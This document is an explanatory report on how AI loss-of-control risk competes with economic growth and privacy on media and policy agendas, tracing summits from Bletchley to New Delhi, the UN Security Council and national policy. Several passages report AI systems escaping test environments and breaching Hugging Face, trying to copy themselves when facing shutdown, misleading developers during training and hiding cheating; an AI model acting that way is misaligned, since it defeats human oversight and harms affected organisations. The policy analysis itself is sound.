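# How loss of control competes with economic benefits and privacy for attention in AI policy and the media

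## What does it mean for an AI risk to be on the agenda?

Governments, news media and the public can attend to only a few issues at a time, and political scientists call those issues an agenda. The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) compete for a place on it with each other and with the technology's expected benefits. One of these risks is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear or practical way to regain it. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for President Emmanuel Macron, saw no evidence that AI could escape human control. In September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council to discuss that risk, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

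New evidence explains part of the shift in attention. But news coverage, the wording of reports and the timing of diplomatic meetings affect how evidence reaches governments, and each can move a risk up or down the agenda even when the danger hasn't changed.

### Loss of control and its rivals

The usual reference for loss of control is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires three things at once: systems capable of undermining control, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting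 that gives them the access to do so.

Their chapter covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves evade oversight or resist shutdown. The sudden takeover familiar from films is one form of this, but active loss could also build up slowly. In passive loss of control, people and institutions gradually come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer what happens, even if no system resists them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "loss of control" for both.

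Misuse is a different risk from loss of control because a person is in control and intends the harm. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse as "malicious use" and loss of control as a "malfunction", though they acknowledge that someone could deliberately build a system to escape control or instruct it to do so. Speakers at the Security Council also distinguished the two. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, listed misuse, such as help with biological weapons, separately from loss of control. A speech about AI-designed pathogens is therefore not evidence that loss of control has reached the agenda.

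Lawmakers have begun to address loss of control without an agreed definition. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should report, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, workable definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The EU wording, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), depends on whether humans can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, uses a similar test in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), based on whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Neither test requires the loss to be lasting.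 *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

The choice of wording affects how much attention the risk gets, because it helps determine whether the risk counts as present or future. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People stopped them, so the episode does not fit what Bengio and colleagues describe. Under the looser tests, it arguably qualified as loss of control for five days. In their February report, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. By September, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that the three conditions had come together in a real system. The panel did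 not predict a severe loss of control.

Privacy concerns are about personal data being collected, used or leaked without the person's agreement, for instance when a company trains a model on private messages. Economic benefits are the higher output, growth and new work that governments hope AI will bring. Bengio and colleagues report that AI usually raises productivity on particular tasks by 20 to 60% in controlled studies and by 15 to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Both topics compete with loss of control, privacy as another harm that needs regulators' time and economic benefits as a reason to limit regulation.

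Even a very long report can't cover every risk. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered privacy, bias, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped all four topics when its scope was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### How issues reach an agenda

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) is the classic study of agenda-setting, the process by which some issues get onto the agenda and others do not. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they measured how much space and prominence nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes gave each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues and the media's had a correlation of about 0.97, where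 1 is a perfect match.

That correlation is striking, but it comes from a small study of a few broad issues in one town, and it cannot show whether voters followed editors or the reverse. A 1982 study by Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested causation by showing volunteers in New Haven edited newscasts over several days. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in US defence came to rank defence higher among the country's problems. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a month of front pages about job losses will lead more people to name jobs as the main AI problem, even if nobody changes their opinion of AI.

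Everett Rogers and James Dearing (1988) later separated the media agenda, the public agenda and the policy agenda, since an issue can rank high on one and be absent from another. A technology can also be on a policy agenda for years before a meeting focuses on a particular group of its risks. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), but no session focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI until September 2026.

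How people describe an issue matters as well as how often they mention it. Robert Entman, in *Framing* (1993), defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Two commentaries on the Paris summit framed the near-absence of loss of control differently. A piece at Tech Policy Press welcomed it, calling the risk of AI escaping control "far-fetched" and naming national security, cybersecurity and disinformation as the real risks. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described it as a setback, noted that companies that had promised safety frameworks in time for Paris got no slot to present them, and urged more safety research. Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung's *Breaking Down AI Safety* (2025) offered another frame, that AI is a tool and the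 danger lies in its use. It warned that portraying AI as a threat in itself could sideline other safety problems. Hung still counted loss of control among the reasons for caution, but a frame built around users and their intentions draws attention more naturally to misuse.

Coverage and framing don't explain why governments act in one month and ignore the same facts in another. John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and changes of office. An issue has its best chance when the three streams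 meet, which Kingdon called a policy window, and these windows close quickly.

September 2026 fits Kingdon's scheme rather well. The summer's incidents supplied the problem, and proposals already existed, including shared incident reporting and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The politics were favorable because France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and world leaders were already in New York for the General Assembly. Kingdon also distinguished the subjects officials take seriously from the shorter list up for decision. Loss of control had reached the longer list. But countries had not agreed on binding rules, because the United States and China remained divided over whether AI needs global guardrails at all, as Reuters noted in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

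Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the shocks that open such windows. He calls them focusing events and defines them as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, concentrated on a particular place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. In cases of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, he found that an event changes policy more when an organised community is ready to use it. The Hugging Face breach, in which agents took some 17,600 actions over five days by Hugging Face's own reconstruction, meets most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. The weakest match is shared knowledge, because an AI incident, unlike an oil slick, may be known only to a company until the company discloses it. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence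 artificielle* (2026) that it would be naive to think governments know of every incident.

Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which gave the issue-attention cycle its name, describes what happens after the shock. At first, experts may be alarmed by a problem that the public has hardly noticed. Then some event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem soon. People come to realize how much the fix would cost and how many people profit from the arrangements behind the problem. Interest fades as they grow discouraged or bored and a newer issue takes over. From then on the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the institutions founded at the peak carry on. The International AI Safety Report has lasted in this way. It came out of the alarm of 2023, and its second edition appeared a year after the Paris summit had turned to other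 themes.

Downs thought the cycle most likely when a problem harms few people, its causes benefit many, and it lacks lasting drama. Loss of control meets the first two conditions, since the agents that might escape also raise productivity. It is dramatic, but between incidents there is little to film, and the danger can feel remote, which psychologists call psychological distance. Downs based his theory on the environmental politics of his day, however, and did not measure attention. Because he gave the stages no fixed length, almost any rise and fall can be made to fit. A rise in attention also does not prove that a danger has grown. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) called an availability cascade, a belief spreads because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

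### Worry and salience

Surveys on AI often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Some measure worry, which is how concerned people say they are when asked about a particular risk. Others measure salience, which is how important people find that risk compared with other issues.

| Risk | "Does this worry you?" (yes) | "Which AI problem matters most?" |
|---|---|---|
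| Scams and fake videos | 78% | 31% |
| Loss of privacy | 74% | 26% |
| Job loss | 71% | 35% |
| Loss of control | 68% | 3% |
| Other or no answer | – | 5% |

Here 680 people worry about loss of control and 30 name it first. Respondents can say yes to every risk on the first question, but the second makes them choose one. A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that two thirds of the public fear losing control of AI, and an opponent could truthfully reply that hardly anyone puts it first. A minister with time for only one bill has more reason to look at the right-hand column, which shows the risks people put first.

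The two columns can also move separately. After a widely reported incident, salience might rise fourfold, from 3% to 12%, while worry rises only from 68% to 71%. Even the right-hand column overstates the prominence of loss of control, because it compares it only with other AI problems. AI as a whole may barely register when compared with prices, crime and health care.

### Measures of attention

Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they count signs of it. Each type of sign relates mainly to one of the three agendas, and each misses some of the attention an issue receives.

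| Measure | Agenda | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of news articles | Media | Tone, prominence and readership; articles that use other words for the same risk |
| Web searches | Public | Motive: a film or a school essay can produce a search as easily as fear can |
| Speeches | Policy | Whether the speaker will act, or was only suiting the audience |
| Wording of declarations | Policy | What negotiators traded away, and how much each phrase matters to those who signed |
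| Opinion polls | Public | Salience, if the poll asks only about worry; strength of feeling |
| Budgets | Policy | Quick changes, since money follows attention late; work under a different label |

Article counts are the easiest to get wrong. A search for "AI safety" also returns articles about cybersecurity and disinformation, while a search for "loss of control" misses articles about rogue AI and may include some about car accidents. The Tech Policy Press piece would count as an article about AI escaping control, although it argued that the summit was right to ignore the subject. Declarations have a similar problem. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned issues of control as well as privacy, fairness and human rights, so checking only whether each term appears would score them all the same.

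Funding is hard to use as evidence that a particular risk is on the agenda, because funding categories rarely match individual risks. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute awarded seed grants totalling up to £4 million for safeguarding societal systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI worldwide in 2024. The grants were for society's resilience to AI in general, so the figures do not show how much, if any, went to loss of control.

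## How have international summits chosen which AI risks to discuss?

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought researchers together to discuss the long-term risks of AI years before any government held a summit on the subject. Its first conference, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, admitted no journalists. It led to an open letter on research priorities, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research soon afterwards. At the second, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, participants voted on proposed principles and kept those that at least 90% of them supported. The resulting 23 principles include personal privacy, shared prosperity, human control and strict safety measures for AI systems that improve themselves. Participants could include all of these partly because the principles were not binding.

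A government hosting a summit picks the title, divides the programme into tracks, draws up the guest list and circulates a draft declaration, and each of these choices makes some risks easier to raise than others. Four summits took place between November 2023 and February 2026, each with a different lead host, so they can be compared, though AI and world politics were changing at the same time.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

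The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that officials defended this narrow scope by pointing out that the G7, the OECD and other forums mostly dealt with different AI questions or consisted of rich countries. Participants discussed four kinds of risk, none devoted to privacy: misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control ("rogue AI"), and the effects of AI's spread through society, such as discrimination and job loss.

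Loss of control was on the programme even though the prevailing view, according to CSIS, was that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled" and posed no existential risk. Delegates also resolved to define a set of decisions that people should not hand to an AI system.

The guest list also affected the discussion. The UK invited China, and CSIS noted that the talks on cyberattacks seemed to cover only criminals and other non-state actors, whereas in Washington much of the worry about AI and cybersecurity concerned China. A host cannot easily invite a government and also schedule a discussion of its spying. Loss of control is easier to discuss because it does not involve accusing any government present of bad intentions. The UK did not invite most of the civil society groups that had come to London, so they met separately at the British Library.

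*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with the benefits of AI, then divides its risks into two groups. The first includes privacy, fairness, accountability and bias, all of which the signatories called "critically important". The second consists of risks at the frontier, which could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories saw a potential for catastrophic harm in frontier risks and set out a work plan for these alone, promising a shared scientific understanding of them, policies to match and a network of researchers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, backed the text, as did the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

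That plan led to the International AI Safety Report. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It also said the UK had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models. Bengio's team kept publishing, so even later hosts who gave loss of control little time received a new review of the evidence shortly before their summits.

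South Korea and the UK co-chaired the next summit in May 2024. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) notes that the organisers dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusion as core themes. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who chaired the leaders' session, stressed a safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystem, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*.

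Loss of control lost ground in the leaders' text at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which ten countries and the EU endorsed, treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and has no passage on AI escaping control. A day later, however, ministers adopted the most precise wording on the subject at any of the four summits. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) recognises that severe risks could arise from a model's capability or propensity "to evade human oversight". Its examples are models that get around safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without human permission.

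The same statement has a long section on innovation that covers productivity, small firms and energy use, and it lists privacy among the principles of AI safety. So the statement covered more subjects under the broader title and still included loss of control. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU supported it, but China, which had signed the declaration at Bletchley, did not.

The ministers also tried to set part of the agenda for the next summit, in France. They planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before that summit. Separately, 16 companies voluntarily promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems.

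### Paris

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, safety became part of one of five themes. The other four were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The agenda did not mention AI escaping human control. Anne Bouverot said in an interview before the summit, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said the Bletchley summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment".

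Whether she was right depends on what counts as evidence. No AI system was known to have escaped its developers' control. But two months earlier, the testing company Apollo Research had put leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown, and some tried and failed to copy themselves to another server. Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research had also found a model strategically misleading its developers during training. These laboratory results showed behaviour that could contribute to a loss of control rather than an actual loss.

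Bouverot and Bengio also disagreed about how much proof a summit needs before it takes up a risk. Bouverot wanted to work from the existing level of scientific consensus. Experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of losing control, so this approach gave organisers little reason to include the subject. Bengio, whose first full report had come out in January, argued for the precautionary principle, under which governments try to prevent a sufficiently severe danger even when scientists have not agreed about it. He also said he fully supported the organisers' aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries.

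France also had a positive case for the wider agenda. Bouverot (2025), in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, wrote that people everywhere wanted to be "real players" in AI rather than customers of a few technology giants. She proposed open models, public datasets with privacy guarantees, and systems that use less energy. She acknowledged public concern about "a loss of control" in the same sentence as concerns about concentrated power, jobs and the environment. Following from this aim, the guest list was much broader than Bletchley's. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists companies of all sizes, researchers, non-governmental organisations and artists among the participants.

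Suspicion of the safety agenda lay behind the case for openness. A French government commission that Bouverot had co-chaired largely dismissed the extreme risks as hype. According to Pouget, it also suggested that others were using those risks to justify barriers to entry that would concentrate AI development in already dominant, mostly American companies. The commission drew attention instead to concentrated power, disruption to work and the erasure of languages and cultures. Pouget thought this would appeal to the many countries that mainly worried about missing out on AI. But he warned that France would have to do more than deny the risks, because expert and public opinion supported caution, the EU's own AI Act covered loss of control, and other governments might suspect France of protecting national companies such as Mistral.

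France was open about its economic interest. Bouverot described the summit as a chance to showcase French AI and announce new investments, and urged Europe not to hold back development "through excessive caution". The Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) also reported that the organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI sector.

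France, the host, had moved safety down a list that still included work, energy and international governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, went further and presented safety as an obstacle to growth. In a recording broadcast by Shivaram (2025), a correspondent for the US network NPR, he reminded the audience that an earlier summit had AI safety in its title and said that his own subject was AI opportunity. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and that winning would take power plants and chip factories.

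The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) reflects the French programme. Its signatories wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, praised the work of Bletchley and Seoul, and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They did not mention loss of control or the severe-risk thresholds ministers had planned in Seoul. The only specific risk they named in the paragraph on trust and safety was to "information integrity", the reliability of what people read and see. Their priorities included access for poorer countries, jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration.

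The United States and the UK refused to sign the Paris summit statement. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed both refusals to national interests and regulation, but the two countries had different reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the UK objected that the statement did too little. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Sources also differ on how many countries signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58, which matches the number of countries on the list attached to the statement. The list also includes the EU and the African Union Commission. AL24 News' figure of 61 came from the French presidency.

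People who worked on AI safety objected before the summit opened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that those concerned about safety thought it had been "downgraded", apparently to signal that France would put no obligations on companies. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a group that campaigns against existential risks from AI, compared the event to a French industry fair. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity afterwards. The think tank RUSI agreed with these critics, but Tech Policy Press thought the change of subject was overdue.

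### New Delhi

India organised the Paris summit with France and hosted the next one, which it named the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Its officials arranged the programme under seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared access to AI resources, and economic growth. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that it was the first of these summits in the Global South, and mentioned a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration in her headline.

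The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) begins from the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares its benefits. That is a reasonable starting point for a country where most people will use AI systems built elsewhere. In a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognised the importance of security, technical solutions and industry-led voluntary measures, and wrote that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, while "safety" and "privacy" do not appear at all.

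This time the United States and the UK both endorsed the text, as did China and Russia. The number of endorsers varies by date and source. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. The copy published by India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, for a total of 89. The counts may differ because some endorsers joined late.

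### The declarations side by side

| Text | Loss of control | Privacy | Economic benefit | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control"; possible catastrophic harm | In a list of issues that need attention | Opening paragraphs; support for "pro-innovation" regulation | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | No mention | A value to protect, with human rights | Innovation is one of three related goals | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
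| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | Models that may "evade human oversight" as a possible severe risk | A principle of AI safety; personal data also appears under innovation | A full section, including productivity and small firms | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | No mention | No mention | Innovation, jobs and growth among the main priorities | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK |
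| New Delhi, February 2026 | No mention | No mention | A section of its own; wide adoption as the route to growth | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, UK and China |

Loss of control and privacy both disappeared from the summit declarations at Paris. Privacy had appeared in all three earlier texts, and loss of privacy is a harm people already suffer, so its removal doesn't fit the common account that Paris moved attention from speculative dangers to present harms. That account is accurate for jobs and energy use. Every declaration since Bletchley's has included economic benefit, which took up a larger share of the text as the specific risks were dropped.

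As the wording on risk grew weaker, the number of countries that signed rose from 28 at Bletchley to 87 in New Delhi. Some of that increase must come from inviting more countries. But the United States and the UK, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi, where the text did not mention safety and every new instrument was voluntary. Governments that disagree about regulation can all support skills training and shared datasets, so a host who wants many signatories has a reason to leave out the disputed risks.

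Most of the wording is also fixed before the leaders arrive. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments unanimously approved the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument on 6 February, four days before the summit began. For New Delhi, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February that is almost identical to the text adopted nine days later. That draft was already a revised version, so governments had probably had some chance to bargain over it.

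A summit's declaration can omit risks that specialists discussed there for hours. The International AI Safety Report is an example of what declarations leave out. Ministers in Seoul welcomed its interim edition as a basis for further work. New editions were available to the hosts in Paris and New Delhi, but neither summit's declaration mentions the report.

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council's presidency passes to a different member each month, and the president can choose a subject for a special meeting. The UK used its turn in July 2023 for the Council's first formal meeting on AI, less than four months before Bletchley. The expert speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, where Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a discussion of AI's opportunities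 and challenges for peace and security, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*.

Members also organised informal sessions on narrower subjects. Security Council Report lists one that Albania and the United Arab Emirates held in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation, and another that Greece, France and South Korea held in April 2025 on trustworthy AI for maintaining peace. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), an overview from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a Council concerned with algorithmic selection of military targets, disinformation, cyber operations and sanctions evasion, and with possible uses of AI in mediation and peacekeeping. The subjects of the sessions and those in the overview all concern how people use AI.

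South Korea made AI the main event of its Security Council presidency in September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi as the expected speakers, and President Lee Jae Myung as chair. Guterres told members that AI was "no longer a distant horizon", according to the United Nations transcript (2025). Yet CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members mostly discussed military misuse, digital inequality and whether rules should be global or national. Bengio was on the programme in both 2025 and 2026, so inviting a scientist known for his warnings about loss of control does not ensure that a meeting will focus on that risk.

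On 23 September 2026, France gave the Security Council a narrower subject, the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France had left loss of control off the agenda of its own summit 19 months earlier. The incidents of summer 2026, including the breach at Hugging Face, happened between the two meetings. The venue also mattered, because the Council deals with threats to international peace and a host has to present AI as one. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that France did this by arguing that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That argument is about misuse, but it also brought loss of control before the Council.

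Bengio told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". By Stanciuc's account, he described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He asked governments to work together on catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to keep going, saying the race was "the product of choices" they made themselves.

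Xinhua reported that the three company heads wanted different things from governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common ways to measure capabilities and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. Amodei wanted shared tests for loss of control and misuse, and a way for countries to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim of the July attack, proposed that developers be required to share full records of what their agents do. But he warned the Council against fear-based stories and science-fiction imagery. He considered unequal access to powerful AI the greatest danger and recommended more open-source tools as a remedy. France had made a similar case in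 Paris.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the meeting, summarised their positions. Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired for France, said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and asked for common rules within the UN. The British foreign secretary argued that countries could enjoy AI's full benefits only with proper regulation. China's ambassador wanted equal weight for development and security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation quoted him as adding that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

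Russia's deputy ambassador put human control first among the ways to reduce AI risk, but said each state should decide on such controls for itself. A count of speakers who favoured human control would therefore include a government that opposed the kind of common rules France wanted. France had persuaded the Council to discuss the risk, but members still disagreed about whether the Council should manage it.

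### More hosts in 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July that year. The General Assembly had created it in 2025 as a forum for every member state, and its subjects ranged from safe AI and human oversight to human rights, open-source software and the needs of countries with little computing power. No single government can narrow that list as the UK did at Bletchley, but loss of control has to share time with all the other subjects. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies still disagree about what the risks are, which safeguards those risks require and who should set them.

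King Charles III held a much smaller meeting on 17 September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The guests included Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Gioino (2026) reported in *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* that the king said "we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late". He described the "existential dangers" of AI "falling into the wrong hands", which is misuse. Huang replied that safe deployment was each company's responsibility and not a matter for a coordinated pause. The king could convene the meeting and attract press coverage, but he could not commit the British government to anything.

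In the same month, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual speeches mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation, compared with five delegations four years earlier. UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) later put the number at 135 leaders. Both counts include speeches about other AI topics, such as fair access, so they don't show how many speakers discussed loss of control.

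Two groups of governments then put forward calls of their own. Norway and Finland led one for the control of frontier AI models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November, according to UN News. France produced the other, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a summit hosted by Macron on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed at the launch. UN News counted 17 states and ten AI developers on 20 November. The number of companies had not changed, so most likely 11 more states joined after the launch.

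The Paris Call put safety back in the title of a French initiative. The signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the promises did not cover many of the developers whose systems could cause a loss of control.

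Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Their programme shows how a smaller country can connect safety to its own needs. UN News reported beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants and had left out military uses of AI. One roundtable would cover access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, because developing countries feared missing out on the benefits of AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries had six. With so few teams, poor countries arguably have a practical stake in the safety of models built elsewhere.

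### What hosts wanted and what they could require

Each host chose an agenda that suited its position. The UK opened its AI Safety Institute around the time of its summit on safety. France had AI companies to promote and feared American dominance, and India wanted wider access and investment. The hosts may still have been sincere, since a government can believe that what serves its own interests also serves the world's, and hosts are likely to know most about the problems they face at home.

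National interest also can't explain everything. France still had Mistral and its hopes for investment in September 2026, when it took loss of control to the Security Council. Something else had changed, most obviously the evidence. A less flattering explanation is that France was following the news and wanted to lead whatever discussion was under way. The public record fits both explanations, since France would have called the same meeting whether it had changed its mind about the risk or only its tactics.

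No summit declaration created a legal duty, so governments could ignore the Bletchley text and companies could fall short of their Seoul commitments without breaking the law. Promises about future agendas were not binding either, and the thresholds promised for Paris did not appear there. The summits had more lasting effects where governments provided money and staff. Countries opened safety institutes, and scientists had a mandate to keep reviewing the evidence.

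The Security Council is different in principle because UN members must carry out its decisions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. France convened a Council briefing, where members listen to speakers and state their positions. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which was one of the more concrete steps that autumn and happened outside these gatherings.

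The organisers of the Bridgetown summit kept its aims modest and planned no negotiated outcome. Gill said of the risk framework that Guterres was proposing, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety systems, with independent oversight. At the summit Guterres asked governments to develop the framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he had no power to make them do it.

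## How have national governments weighed loss of control against economic growth?

Unlike a summit host, a national government can order a company to report on an AI model, test it or take it off the market. But a government that slows a developer risks losing investment and, many officials fear, its lead over a rival state. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have all promised growth from AI, and each has described loss of control in at least one official document. They differ more in whether anyone has a duty to act on that risk.

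### The United States

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included loss of control in a legal definition. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", large models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model could do this, for example, by helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests.

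The duty was light, initially applying only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress counts only two main kinds of rule for AI and cloud companies in the order, and considers both minor compared with what came later. A new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department tested models by agreement with their developers.

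President Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the order as a hindrance to innovation, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This ended the reporting duty and removed the definition that mentioned evasion of human control. The testing office remained, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control does not fit that phrase well, because the evidence for it then came mostly from laboratory tests.

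Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 responded to that order, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). In the plan, the administration stressed above all the danger that another country might win the AI race. Its opening passage, which the think tank CNAS reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), described a race for "global dominance" and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The White House's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) announced a "new golden age of human flourishing" and more than 90 federal actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

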